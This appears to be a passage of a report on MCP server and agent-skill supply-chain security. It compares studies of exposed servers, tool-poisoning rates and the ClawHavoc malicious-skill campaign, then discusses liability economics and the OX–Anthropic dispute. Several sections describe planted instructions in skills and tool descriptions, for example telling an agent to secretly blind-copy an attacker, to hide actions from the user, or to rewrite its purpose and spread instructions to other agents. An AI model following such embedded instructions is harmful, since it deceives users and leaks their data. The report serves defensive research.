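| No OAuth | 69.55% | 91.8% |
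| No credential needed | 40.55% | 23% |

The remaining differences probably have to do with how each study selected its servers. Zhou and colleagues took candidates from two search engines for internet-connected systems, contacted 28,715 addresses and confirmed 7,973 servers. *Exposed by Design* used eleven sources but left out servers that rejected every probe before giving a useful answer. This excluded some of the best-protected servers, so the 91.8% is probably too high for live servers as a whole. However, some of the fixed tokens were empty or easy to guess, which left those servers little better than open. Both studies cover only part of the total, since Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* (2026) counted more than 21,000 servers by 6 May.

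Kraishan's 6.8% is the share of published code that would leave a server open, whether or not anyone runs it that way. The two internet studies instead counted running remote servers, many of which may not be in the official registry.

Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues examined in a random selection were tests or demonstrations with no sensitive data. One, however, was a company's internal customer database that let anyone query more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses. Attackers look for such servers. The SANS Internet Storm Center has observed automated scanners that search the internet for MCP servers and try to list their tools, although this shows only probing. If the volunteer hosted the calendar server without a login, a stranger who found it might be able to read the company's appointments using the credential stored there.

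Zhou and colleagues tested 119 MCP servers that use OAuth and found at least one security flaw in every one, 325 in total. But they had started with 2,428 servers and excluded duplicates, servers that did not let new programs register automatically, and servers they could not test, including 316 behind strict company access controls. The excluded servers may have included the better-run ones.

### Early counts and dead entries

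The first large counts date from 2025, when the ecosystem was smaller and less settled. As Kraishan summarises them, Hasan and colleagues found general vulnerabilities in 7.2% of 1,899 open-source servers, and Li and Gao identified 833 vulnerable servers among 67,057 registry entries (1.2%). Kraishan suspects that differences between scanners explain the gap between such figures as much as differences between servers do. Hasan and colleagues also reported tool poisoning in 5% of servers, a figure that is still cited. *AgentBound* (2025) notes that this figure comes from a scan of only 73 servers, so it represents about four servers.

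Also in 2025, Guo and colleagues crawled six marketplaces and judged more than half of the listed projects invalid or of little value. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) reports that Guo and colleagues collected 8,060 servers.

Many catalogue entries still do not work. In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) drew 400 npm servers at random from a census of 24,135 and tried to start each one without repairing it. Only 48.8% completed the opening exchange of messages. Another 37.5% never started, and 13.3% failed because they needed a credential. When Afsar tested a hand-picked list in the same way, 66.7% of the servers worked, so studies based on such lists overstate how many of the registry's servers work.

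The other percentages may therefore overstate how many listed servers pose a risk in use. Kraishan scanned code whether or not it ran, and Chen and colleagues' agents repaired servers that an ordinary user might have given up on. A server that never starts cannot mislead an agent, though its package might still do harm during installation. If flaws are equally common in working and broken servers, the reported percentages also hold for working servers, but only about half of the flawed servers pose a risk in use. None of these studies reports whether flaws are equally common in both groups.

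### Stars and verification badges

An administrator who can't review code may look at a server's stars instead. Kraishan found almost no correlation (0.008) between stars and the number of alerts. Among servers of the same age and code size, however, the odds of a high-severity alert are about one-fifth as high for a server with 1,000 stars as for one with none. Popular servers tend to be larger, and larger servers have more alerts, which offsets much of this advantage.

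Kraishan also sorted the servers by stars into ten equal groups. The most popular group had the lowest share of high-severity alerts, 7.5%, and the second-lowest group had the highest, 18.6%. Stars can't explain this peak, because 7,156 servers have none, enough to fill the four lowest groups. The second-lowest group is therefore no more popular than the groups next to it. This rules out Kraishan's suggestion that its servers have enough visibility to attract users but not enough to attract reviewers.

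TrendAI found that the average number of issues per server changed little with popularity and hardly differed between verified and unverified servers. One developer with servers of up to 1,000 stars had also published a server with over 100 stars that could run any Python code a caller sent. Seven servers from a commercial vendor of database connectors had 77 issues in total. Sun and colleagues found a flaw in bytebot, a project with 11,000 stars, that let an attacker take full control of the isolated environment it runs in.

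These findings are weaker evidence against stars and badges than they appear. Kraishan and TrendAI both compared popularity with alerts that had not been corrected for false alarms, and false alarms scattered across all servers would hide a real difference. The meaning of a badge also varies by directory. Some directories inspect code, some look at stars and visitor numbers, and some confirm who owns the server. Confirming the owner gives no reason to expect fewer programming mistakes. The findings do show that neither stars nor badges can replace a review of the server.

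### Tool poisoning: zero or 22%

Kraishan found no tool poisoning, which is compatible with Ox Security's November figure of 22% for prompt injection or tool poisoning because Ox's figure covers only servers it had already flagged. If, hypothetically, Ox had examined 20,000 servers and flagged 100, the 22% would be 22 servers, or 0.11% of those examined. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Ox analysed 542,207 components of four kinds but does not give the number of MCP servers examined or flagged.

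The two teams also looked in different places. Kraishan read code on GitHub, whereas 67% of the MCP servers in Ox's data ran on infrastructure controlled by their publishers. A harmful description on such a server might never appear in a public repository. Ox could identify a source owner for only 70%. It also found that 82% were malicious from the first version it saw, so there was no clean version to compare them with.

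Kraishan found no cases of tool poisoning among 14,353 servers, which gives a 95% interval with an upper limit of 0.027%, or about four servers. But the poisoning patterns apply to tool descriptions, and the scanner recovered these from only 4,238 of the 13,051 repositories. Using 4,238 in the same formula raises the upper limit to 0.09%. Even that limit covers only poisoning that the patterns recognise, such as an instruction to ignore earlier instructions or hide an action from the user.

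*On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) shows how much such a scanner might miss. It reports a test of Cisco's scanner, restricted to pattern matching, on the tool lists from 1,907 agent sessions. The scanner flagged 15.9% of the cases in which the researchers had tampered with the server and 16.3% of the untampered ones, so its alerts were no help in identifying tampering. It missed reworded instructions and code changes that left the description unchanged. These rates may not carry over to the different scanner that Kraishan used, but rewording is a problem for any scanner that relies on pattern matching.

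Two other studies report cases of poisoning or injection but did little to check them. *Exposed by Design* classifies 47 of its 414 servers under tool poisoning, a category that also includes servers that change their tools during a session. Automatic tests flagged these servers, and the author has not measured the tests' precision. TrendAI classifies 185 prompt injection issues as malicious behaviour. It associates them especially with servers that take questions in ordinary language, which suggests that some are flaws in servers not designed to be malicious.

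### What range holds for each kind of risk

None of these studies estimates what share of servers are malicious. Kraishan's data suggest that less than 0.1% of servers in the official registry contain openly worded tool poisoning. Malicious code could be more common without appearing in those data, since none of the eight classes describes a server that secretly sends its users' data to its publisher, as the fake Postmark server did.

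The better-checked estimates of the share of servers that are vulnerable range from about 0.3% to about 3%. The lower figure covers three kinds of flaw that researchers triggered through an agent, and the higher figure covers a wider set that reviewers confirmed by reading code. The true share may be higher because every method misses some flaws. The range excludes TrendAI's 23.3% and the scanners' 96.89% because they are based on alerts of uncertain quality.

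Between 23% and 41% of live remote servers accepted calls without any credential, which matters to people who connect to them. For people who plan to run the code themselves, the relevant finding is that about 7% of the registry servers Kraishan scanned had code that would allow such calls.

Powerful tools are common, however they are defined. Noma and Island found risky capabilities in roughly 40% to 76% of servers, and according to Help Net Security, Noma found that one in four servers exposes an agent to code execution. Powerful tools' share of use is also growing. In *How are AI agents used?* (2026), Stein analysed 177,436 tools, using downloads to estimate use. Tools that change something outside the agent rose from 27% of use to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026.

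Closed-source servers are the largest gap in the code studies. Kraishan had no code for 7,290 registered servers, a third of the total, and excluded them rather than assume they were safe. Some repositories were no longer available, but 4,453 servers had never declared a usable one. Internet scans can reach remote servers that have no public code, but they reveal little about what a publisher does with the data it receives. Servers that companies run on their own networks do not appear in these studies. Every figure also describes servers only at the time of the scan, and many change afterwards.

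None of these studies counts the people harmed by MCP servers. To estimate the rate of harm from the share of flawed servers, researchers would need to know how many people use each server, what access they give it and how often attacks succeed.

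## How often agent skills in public marketplaces are malicious

Several studies have estimated what share of agent skills are malicious, with results ranging from 0.16% to about 12%. The highest rate comes from one marketplace, ClawHub, in the first days of February 2026, when a single campaign had flooded it with fake skills. Researchers confirmed less than 1% of skills as malicious on ClawHub about a month later, and in other marketplaces. They could study skills this way because a skill is a set of files that they can download and read. None of the studies of MCP servers estimated what share were malicious.

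### The ClawHub campaign

ClawHub is the public marketplace for OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant that people run on their own computers. OpenClaw was previously called Clawdbot and Moltbot (The Hacker News, 2026), and it became very popular in early 2026. Users typically let it read their files, run commands and log in to other services. To publish a skill on ClawHub, a person needed only a file of instructions and a GitHub account at least one week old, and nobody reviewed the skill first.

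*ClawHavoc*, a report by the Chinese security company Antiy, dates the first malicious skill to 27 January 2026. The skill posed as a trading bot for Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. On 31 January, seven accounts published 386 malicious skills, and one of those accounts published 354 of them. OpenSourceMalware, which keeps records of malicious packages, also counted 386 but dated them from 31 January to 2 February. All the skills used the same attacker-controlled server, so one group was probably behind the accounts.

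The security company Koi (2026) audited all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found that 341 of them, or 11.9%, were malicious. Its researcher Oren Yomtov worked with his own OpenClaw assistant and checked every finding himself. Of the malicious skills, 335 used nearly identical tactics. Koi named this campaign ClawHavoc and disclosed it on 1 February.

A ClawHavoc skill looked like a professional product, for example a tool that summarises YouTube videos. Its instructions included a "Prerequisites" section that listed a helper program as required. Windows users had to download an archive and open it with a password printed next to the link. The password kept antivirus software from scanning the archive's contents. Mac users had to paste a command into the terminal, the window for typed commands. The command displayed a harmless-looking web address, but an encoded part of the command fetched a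 program from the attackers' server. The skill itself contained no malware, only instructions to install it, which either the user or the agent could follow.

The Mac program was Atomic Stealer, which criminals rent out for $500 to $1,000 a month. It steals system and browser passwords, Telegram chats, documents, the keys programmers use to log in to other machines, and data from more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. The Windows program could record what the user typed. According to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, Trend Micro separately confirmed that skills on ClawHub were spreading the Mac malware.

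The attackers chose names that people were likely to search for. Koi counted 111 skills for cryptocurrency users, 57 for YouTube, and 29 whose names were variants or misspellings of "clawhub". Another 17 claimed to connect the assistant to Google's email, calendar and documents. An honest calendar skill published that week would have been hard to tell apart from the malicious ones. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) notes that nothing distinguished the attackers' accounts in advance from those of legitimate new publishers.

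The six malicious skills outside the main campaign used other methods. Two were working Polymarket search tools with a hidden line of code that gave the attacker control of the computer whenever someone ran a search. One posed as a weather tool and sent the assistant's file of account keys to an outside address. The other three asked users to install a fake login program. Its Mac version came from the same server address as the ClawHavoc malware, so these three may belong to the main campaign.

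Later counts were higher. By 5 February, Antiy had identified 1,184 malicious packages in ClawHub's history, all from 12 accounts. On 16 February, Koi raised its count to 824, more than double its earlier figure. The malicious share still fell to about 7.7% because ClawHub had grown to more than 10,700 skills.

Other estimates are higher. Unit 42 cites an early estimate by Bitdefender that about 17% of the skills it analysed were malicious. *SKILLLITE* (2026) repeats a figure from Cisco that over 800 malicious skills made up roughly 20% of ClawHub. ClawHub had roughly 4,000 skills in the first days of February, so the 20% probably comes from dividing a later count of malicious skills by that earlier total.

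ClawHub's operators removed most of the malicious skills and later added automatic screening, although *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) reports that the scanners give conflicting results.

### Counts by other researchers

In the same week as Koi's study, Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026) at the security company Snyk scanned all 3,984 skills that ClawHub had ever hosted up to 3 February (*Technical Report*). Their scanner found at least one critical issue, such as signs of prompt injection, malicious code or a suspicious download, in 534 skills (13.4%). The team manually confirmed that 76 skills (1.9%) were malicious.

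The count of 76 is a minimum, because the team did not have time to review every skill the scanner had flagged. Koi's audit suggests the true number was much higher. If the 3,984 skills include the 341 that Koi identified, at least 8.6% were malicious, and many of the unreviewed alerts were probably correct.

Snyk's (2026) public announcement of these results is less reliable than the technical report. Its headline mentions 1,467 malicious payloads, but that is the number of skills with any security issue, including legitimate skills that read text from the open web. The headline also puts prompt injection at 36%, while the scanner flagged it in only 2.6% of ClawHub's skills. The announcement says the 3,984 skills came from both ClawHub and another marketplace, skills.sh. According to the technical report, the team scanned only the 100 most used skills on skills.sh and found no critical issues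 in them.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, applied a stricter test to other marketplaces. In January 2026 they collected 98,380 skills from skills.rest and skillsmp.com, two catalogues that index skills in public GitHub repositories. The study then narrowed these down in three steps:

1. Text patterns and a language model flagged 4,287 skills (4.4%) as suspicious.
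2. The researchers ran each of these in an isolated environment that contained fake passwords and keys, and recorded what it did. Of the 4,287, 762 did something suspicious.
3. Two researchers reviewed the 762 independently and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of all the skills collected.

One of the 157 was an email skill with instructions for the agent to blind-copy the attacker on every message with several recipients and not mention this to the user. These few sentences were enough to do much the same thing as the fake Postmark server, which needed code.

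The 0.16% is also a minimum. The researchers rechecked 413 of the suspicious skills they had not confirmed as malicious and found that 1.9% were attacks the test had missed. At that rate, there would be about 80 more among all the unconfirmed skills, raising the total to 0.24%. Another 93.2% of the rechecked skills contained triggers that had not gone off during the 60-second test. If every skill with such a trigger were malicious, the rate would be about 4%. However, a dormant trigger is weak evidence of an attack, since many legitimate programs wait for a particular file or account before acting.

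*MalSkills* (2026) covers the most marketplaces, with 150,108 different skills collected from seven of them around March 2026. Its scanning tool, which combines fixed rules with a language model, flagged 620 skills, and manual review confirmed 400 as malicious (0.27% of all the skills collected). The tool had caught 92 of 100 known malicious skills in an earlier test.

Tencent's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* covers nearly 50,000 ClawHub skills scanned in April, but it does not yield a comparable rate of malicious skills. Many of its figures describe what skills can do, such as the 27,818 skills (74.6%) it reports as requesting network access, which most legitimate skills would need too. The percentages also don't match the stated total. This one implies about 37,300 skills, and another implies about 42,000. The scan is better evidence of how attacks changed. Tencent reports that the crude attacks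 of February had largely disappeared, but it found a skill with a hidden backdoor that had passed ClawHub's new checks. The skill fetched data from an outside server and decoded it in a way that let the server run any code on the user's machine.

| Study | Marketplace | Date in 2026 | Skills | Flagged by a scanner | Counted as malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | ClawHub | 1 February | 2,857 | – | 341 (11.9%) |
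| Koi | ClawHub | 16 February | over 10,700 | – | 824 (7.7%) |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | ClawHub, including removed skills | up to 3 February | 3,984 | 534 (13.4%) | 76 (1.9%) |
| *MalSkills* | ClawHub | about March | 37,858 | 252 (0.67%) | 230 (0.61%) |
| *MalSkills* | Seven marketplaces | about March | 150,108 | 620 (0.41%) | 400 (0.27%) |
| Liu and colleagues | skills.rest and skillsmp.com | January | 98,380 | 4,287 (4.4%) | 157 (0.16%) |

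### Why the rates run from 0.16% to 12%

The highest rate in the table is about 75 times the lowest, and one campaign, ClawHavoc, accounts for most of the difference. Without its 335 skills, Koi's result would be 6 malicious skills out of 2,522, or 0.24%, which is close to the rates for the other marketplaces. Liu and colleagues could not have found the campaign's main wave because they collected their skills in January and did not include ClawHub.

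The measured rate within ClawHub also fell over time, from 11.9% on 1 February to 0.61% in about March. Part of the fall came from growth in the total number of skills. If ClawHub had removed nothing and attackers had added nothing after Koi's second count, the 824 malicious skills would have been 2.2% of 37,858. The rest of the fall must come from removals or from malicious skills that the *MalSkills* tool missed, and probably from both. *MalSkills* lists instructions that send users to outside downloads, the main ClawHavoc method, among the attacks its tool tends to miss.

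The share of skills that are malicious differs between marketplaces even when the same team measures it with the same tool. *MalSkills* reports 230 malicious skills among 37,858 entries on ClawHub (0.61%), but only 7 among 30,789 on skills.sh (0.02%). These totals include some duplicates, but they could not explain a 27-fold difference.

Estimates also depend on the method. On skills.rest, Liu and colleagues confirmed 21 malicious skills among 25,187 (0.08%), while *MalSkills* confirmed 58 among 9,643 (0.6%). The two studies collected their data about two months apart, so new attacks may explain some of the difference. But Liu and colleagues also counted a skill only if they observed it misbehaving, whereas *MalSkills* judged skills by reading them. Reading is more likely to catch a skill that waits for a certain date or leaves the harmful step to the user.

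Finally, some percentages refer to flagged skills and others to confirmed ones. The flagged share was 27 times the confirmed share in Liu and colleagues' study, but only 1.6 times for the seven marketplaces in *MalSkills*, because that tool flagged skills much more selectively. A standard correction factor therefore can't reliably convert a flagged share into a confirmed one. It would also fail for the Snyk team's 13.4%, where most of the gap between flagged and confirmed skills may exist only because nobody had time to check the rest.

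### A few uploaders behind most malicious skills

*MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) includes the largest of these collections of real malicious skills that reviewers have checked individually. The collection contains 703 skills, all published on ClawHub by 50 accounts. Two of the accounts published 569 of them, or 81%. Fake prerequisites like those of ClawHavoc appear in 86.3% of the skills, and 35% target cryptocurrency.

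This collection probably exaggerates the concentration because the researchers started from skills that security companies had already reported, then looked for others by the same accounts. That made prolific attackers more likely to be included, along with everything they had published. But studies that started from whole marketplaces found a similar pattern. Two accounts published 90% of the malicious packages that Antiy identified in ClawHub's history. In Liu and colleagues' data, one attacker made 85 of the 157 malicious skills. Each of the 85 imitated a different brand, but all used the same template, with 26 identical lines.

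An average rate therefore mostly measures how many copies the busiest attacker made. Without that attacker, Liu and colleagues' rate would be 0.07% instead of 0.16%. If the same person had published 850 copies instead of 85, the rate would have been 0.93%, with the same number of attackers. The usual margin of error is also far too narrow, because it treats the 157 skills as independent cases. It gives a 95% interval from about 0.13% to 0.19%, but one more campaign could push the rate well outside that range.

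The rates of 0.07% and 0.24%, which leave out the large campaigns, are also misleading as measures of the real risk. On 1 February, about one in eight skills on ClawHub was malicious, regardless of who had published them. Marketplace risk seems to be low most of the time and very high for short periods, so a yearly average overstates the usual risk and understates the risk during those periods.

Copying affects the share of publishers who are malicious less than the share of skills that are. ClawHub had 17,130 authors in March 2026, so the 50 malicious accounts in *MalSkillBench* would be about 0.3% of them. This figure is rough because ClawHub may have deleted many of the 50 before anyone counted the authors, other malicious accounts may be missing, and one person can run several accounts. Tencent found three accounts with nearly the same name that had published a total of 551 skills. It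 suspected that a single operation ran all three, but did not call the skills malicious.

The less common attacks may be harder to deal with. Anyone who has seen one ClawHavoc skill can search for hundreds of near-copies, but 12 of the 703 skills tried to take over the agent itself, which requires no familiar malware. One of these added a command to a coding assistant's settings that made it fetch and run the attacker's code at the start of every session, even if the user never used the skill again. Two others rewrote the agent's stated purpose so that it would serve the attacker and spread the same instructions to other agents.

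### Flaws in honest skills

Counts of malicious skills leave out honest skills that an attacker could exploit. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the source of the ClawHub total above, looked for these in all 48,682 skills on ClawHub in March 2026. A scanner flagged 848 skills in which text from the agent could end up running as a command. Manual review confirmed 315 of them, or 0.65% of all the skills. This is almost the same as the share of ClawHub skills that *MalSkills* confirmed as malicious at about that time.

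Another 1,555 skills (3.2%) relied on outside packages with publicly known flaws. Most posed no immediate danger, because text from the agent could reach the flawed part of the package in only 47 skills.

The researchers also gave a live agent 200 of the flagged skills, along with content containing a planted attack. The planted command ran in 48.5% of cases, usually on the agent's own command line before the skill had started. A flaw in the skill itself was responsible in only 5.0%. The main weakness in this test was how the agent launched programs, which fixing the skills would not have solved.

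### Installations and victims

All these rates are shares of listed skills, and the malicious share of installations could be much lower. For example, if 100 of 1,000 listed skills are malicious and have ten installations each, while the other 900 have 1,000 each, then 10% of listings are malicious but only about 0.1% of installations are. The clean result for the 100 most used skills on skills.sh suggests that the share of installations is indeed lower.

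The chance of installing a malicious skill could also be higher if malicious skills reach the top of the rankings. Tencent reports that at the height of the ClawHub campaign, five of the seven most downloaded skills were malicious. But ClawHub's download numbers were easy to fake. In March 2026 the security company Silverfort discovered that anyone could raise a skill's count without limit and without logging in, and it pushed its own test skill to the top of the rankings. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* reports that the ClawHavoc attackers also inflated their download counts and ratings. Fake downloads can lead to real ones, because people choose popular skills, and so do OpenClaw agents that pick skills for themselves, according to Tencent.

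Even a real download of a malicious skill does not necessarily lead to theft. In the ClawHavoc attacks, the user still had to install a supposed helper program, and anyone who became suspicious at that point lost nothing. But removing a skill from ClawHub does not delete the copies people have already made. *Skills Are Not Islands* (Jia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports copies of clawhub1, one of the malicious skills from February, in an unrelated public repository.

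There is little published evidence about victims. Antiy counted 14,285 downloads for 60 malicious packages still online on 5 February, about 238 each. Tencent puts the whole campaign at 247,693 confirmed installations and $2.3 million in stolen cryptocurrency, but names no source for either figure. The installations average about 209 for each of the 1,184 malicious packages, which is so close to Antiy's average that Tencent's installation figure may be the sum of ClawHub's download counts. If so, it includes any fake downloads and doesn't show how many people ran the malware. The $2.3 million can't be checked this way. Koi's audit lists what Atomic Stealer can take from a computer, but not how many computers it reached.

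## Why responsibility for tool safety is divided

At least eight parties can affect how likely a tool is to cause harm, and most of them lose little when it does. The table shows what each party can see, change and lose when the volunteer's calendar server runs locally on an employee's computer. The last column leaves out fines and damages.

| Party | Can see | Can change | Loses if the server does harm |
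|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher (the volunteer) | The code, and any bug reports people send | The code, the tool descriptions, the timing of updates | Some reputation, but no income, since the server is free |
| Package host (npm) | The uploaded files, the publisher's account, download counts | Whether the package stays available | Some trust and staff time |
| Registry | The entry and who controls the name in it | Which servers it lists | Some trust |
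| Protocol maintainers | The specification, the official software kits, reported flaws | The defaults that new projects start with | Some of the protocol's reputation |
| Maker of the host application | How its program displays tools and asks for approval | Warnings, confirmation steps, blocked servers | Perhaps the company as a customer |
| Model maker | The text its model receives, if it runs the model and its privacy terms allow staff to look | How readily the model obeys text in a tool description, and which tools it suggests | Some reputation, perhaps customers |
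| Deployer (the company) | The installed servers, their permissions, any logs it keeps | Which servers and versions it installs, and which accounts they can use | Data, money, clients' trust |
| User (the employee) | The request, the answer, whatever the confirmation dialog displays | Whether a call goes ahead | Private messages and appointments |

None of the parties in the table sees the whole installation. The volunteer knows the code but doesn't know that the company also runs an email server. The company knows about both servers but probably hasn't read the code of either. The host application handles all the descriptions, calls and results, but it runs on the company's computers, so its maker may never receive a record of them.

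*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) calls this division of responsibility the "many hands problem". The paper, which is about the EU's AI Act, argues that agents widen the information gaps between model providers, system providers and deployers. Outside publishers add another gap, because a volunteer who publishes a tool has no dealings with any of the three.

### Who could avoid the harm most cheaply

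Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, measure the efficiency of risky activities by adding the cost of accidents to the cost of avoiding them. To keep the sum low, the loss should fall on whoever can avoid it most cheaply, because that party then has a reason to compare the two costs and act. Schäfer and Schönenberger (1998) call this party the "cheapest cost avoider".

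Suppose 200 companies use the calendar server, and a flaw lets anyone who sends an invitation run commands on an employee's computer. The volunteer could fix the flaw in an afternoon, at a cost of $200. A company would have to pay $1,000 for a code review to find it, but would expect to lose $400 if it did nothing.

No company orders the review, because it costs $1,000 and each company's expected loss from the flaw is only $400. The volunteer loses nothing from the flaw and may prefer to spend the afternoon on something else. Across the 200 companies, expected losses total $80,000, which $200 of work would have prevented.

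The 200 companies are unlikely to each pay the volunteer a dollar, because they don't know about the flaw or about each other, and each would prefer the other 199 to pay. Calabresi and Melamed accept that bargaining would lead to an efficient result under any starting rule if it cost nothing, but only if this means that everyone has perfect knowledge and no one can enjoy the benefit without paying.

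Who can most easily prevent a harm depends on the kind of harm. The publisher of a malicious server will not fix it, so the package host or registry that can remove it is better placed to act. If somebody leaves a server open to the internet, whoever runs it can most easily secure it. In the attack that uses a calendar invitation to make the assistant email out private appointments, the volunteer who maintains the calendar tool can do little, because the tool has to pass event titles to the assistant. The company using the assistant can require approval for every email to an outsider, or the maker of the chat app can build in that step once for all its customers.

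Placing the cost on the volunteer would also be awkward, because someone who gives software away probably can't pay $80,000, and many such people would stop publishing. Calabresi and Melamed include the distribution of wealth, along with efficiency, among the reasons for placing a cost on a particular party. When it is unclear who could avoid the harm most cheaply, they would place the cost on whoever can most easily get that party to act.

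The maker of the chat app is a plausible candidate under this fallback. It has a contract with the company, and volunteers who want users have a reason to meet its conditions for a catalogue listing. The company has no such leverage over a stranger who charges nothing. However, a maker that had to pay for every loss might refuse all servers from individuals, and its customers would lose the useful ones.

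### Why those who could act often don't

Ross Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) argues that bad incentives cause insecurity at least as much as technical faults do. Its main example is fraud at cash machines. When a customer disputed a transaction in the United States, the bank had to prove the customer wrong, but in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the burden of proof fell on the customer, for whom it was almost impossible to meet. Banks there grew careless, and epidemics of fraud followed. US banks suffered much less fraud although they spent less on security.

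Anderson's general rule is to expect trouble wherever the party able to protect a system is not the one that suffers when it fails. The banking example fits this rule well, although a comparison of a few countries can't rule out other causes. The company with the calendar server is in much the same position as the British bank customer. If private appointments leak, the company may be unable to show whether the volunteer's code, a stranger's invitation or the model's mistake caused the leak. *Economics of Information Security* (2005) names such diffuse liability for attacks as one reason the internet is insecure.

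Anderson also describes computer owners who might pay $100 to protect their own machines but not $1 to stop those machines from attacking Amazon or Microsoft. The economist Hal Varian proposed charging network operators the cost of attacks that came from their networks. The operators could then pressure their users. This is close to Calabresi and Melamed's fallback, with the network operator in place of the chat app's maker.

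Anderson and Moore's *The Economics of Information Security* (2006) gives another reason platform vendors tend to neglect security while they are building their market position. A new platform needs outside developers, and strict security makes those developers' work harder. MCP fits this explanation, since its first design principle is that servers should be extremely easy to build. Anderson and Moore also explain that vendors later add excessive security to lock customers in, which fits MCP less well because it is an open standard that competing companies use.

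Publishers gain little from being careful either. Anderson and Moore use the economist George Akerlof's example of a town with 50 good used cars worth $2,000 each and 50 bad ones worth $1,000. Buyers can't tell them apart, so they won't pay $2,000 for any car. Owners of good cars refuse to sell, and the price falls to about $1,000. Most MCP servers are free, so a similar effect would have to lower publishers' effort instead of prices. If the volunteer spends a month making the calendar server safe, administrators who can't see the difference have no reason to choose it over a careless rival.

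Adding more parties does not necessarily make a system safer. Anderson and Moore distinguish systems whose reliability depends on everyone's combined effort from those whose reliability depends on the least careful participant. Testing depends on combined effort, so more testers make a program safer. An assistant with ten servers often depends on the least careful publisher, since nine careful publishers can't make up for a tenth whose tool description misdirects the model.

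If the volunteer hosted the server remotely, the company would also face what economists call a hidden-action problem, in which one side can't see actions by the other that affect the outcome. For example, the volunteer could stop installing security updates on the machine that runs the server, and the company would notice no change in the calendar.

### The dispute over starting local servers

In April 2026, OX Security and Anthropic, which created MCP, argued in public about which of these parties should act. Infosecurity Magazine's *Systemic Flaw in MCP Protocol Could Expose 150 Million Downloads* dates OX's report to 15 April. OX wanted Anthropic to change how MCP starts local servers, and Anthropic had declined.

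The settings entry for a local server contains a command. MCP's official software kits, the ready-made code that developers build into their products, pass this command to the operating system, which runs it as a new program. The host application and the server then exchange messages through the program's standard input and output (stdio). The kits do not check that the command starts an MCP server. If it starts something else, they report an error only after the command has run. Code excerpts that Cantina, a security firm, published show that the agent framework LangChain exposes the same setting one layer higher.

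The feature is meant to run commands that a company's administrator chooses. It becomes dangerous when a product lets a stranger supply them. According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector*, OX first found the problem in GPT Researcher, a product that let users configure their own server and ran any command they entered. OX then ran commands on six live services with paying customers.

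The download and server counts in the title of OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* are a poor guide to how many systems an attacker could enter. The download count includes products that give outsiders no access to the setting, and the 200,000 servers are an upper limit. The six services and the ten affected products that OX lists by name are stronger evidence.

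#### The case for changing the kits

OX argues that everyone who builds on the official kits inherits this behaviour without any warning. Tens of thousands of developers, most of them not security specialists, would each have to discover the danger and guard against it. According to OX, a single change to the kits would protect every downstream project. OX's experience suggests that fixing products one at a time is slow. It sent more than 30 reports, but of the ten products it listed, it had marked only three as patched.

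OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* proposes two changes. In the first, developers would prepare a list of permitted commands, and users could choose only from that list. In the second, developers would have to set a flag in their code to acknowledge that they were allowing arbitrary commands. In this "dangerous mode", they should check all input.

#### The case for leaving them alone

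A host application must start a program to use a local server, and Anthropic called this behaviour "expected". Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* explains that a malicious local server can already run any code because someone has chosen to run the server. The stdio connection was never meant to isolate the server from the rest of the computer, so deployers who want isolation must add it themselves.

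The strongest technical argument, as VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* presents it, is that filtering commands would either break the connection or move the danger one layer down. The calendar server, like many servers from npm, is started with npx, a launcher that downloads and runs whichever package the settings name. A filter that allows npx therefore allows almost any program on npm, while one that blocks npx also blocks the calendar server.

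OX's own tests support this argument. Flowise, a tool for building agents, already accepted only certain commands and removed special characters from them. OX got around this filter in one step by using a command that Flowise allowed. A filter in the official kits that checked only the program's name would have the same weakness.

Anthropic also told OX that the change "requires explicit user permission". According to OX, Anthropic holds developers responsible for checking input. VentureBeat cautions that this comes from OX's account and that Anthropic has made no public statement. But ITPro reports that Anthropic has since updated its security policy, which now advises caution with stdio and makes developers responsible for securing code.

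#### Weighing the two

The argument from permission covers only some cases, such as a coding assistant that asks its user before editing the settings file. On the six live services, the attacker entered the command, and the service's operator would have borne the loss. Coding assistants also handle permission differently. OX Security's *The MCP Supply Chain Risk* reports that Copilot displayed an explicit warning, while an attack on Windsurf needed no user approval.

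OX's remedies are weaker than its diagnosis. A fixed list of complete commands would be much harder to get around than Flowise's filter. But each developer would have to write the list, so other products would not be protected automatically, and a chat app that lets customers add any server can't use one. The flag would be easy to add, but OX's example sets it for an ordinary, fixed command. If every local server needed the flag, developers would probably copy it into their code without thinking. Any change to the kit would also reach a product only when its developer installed the new version.

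Calabresi and Melamed's two steps help separate the claims. Only a product's developer knows whether strangers can reach the setting, so the developer is usually the cheapest avoider of this flaw. The kits' maintainers can most cheaply get thousands of developers to look for it. Anthropic therefore has a good case against a general filter but a poor one against a prominent warning in the kits. Such a warning would take little work and would reach developers who never read a security policy.

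flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a critical blog post, quotes replies from several other companies, each of which placed responsibility elsewhere. LangChain said that each application's developer is responsible for checking input. Cursor pointed to the user, who has to click "accept". FastMCP, a framework for building servers, answered that it was following the MCP specification, but the specification's security policy leaves isolation to deployers. OX directed its demands at Anthropic, although MCP by then belonged to the Agentic AI Foundation.

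Neither of OX's changes would make the calendar server safer. The company wants this server to start, so its command would be on the list, and the volunteer's code would still run with the employee's rights.

### Abandoned servers that agents choose from memory

In the OX dispute, a person usually chose the product, but Glow Labs, a security company's research team, described a case in which the agent made the choice. Help Net Security reported the findings in *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched*.

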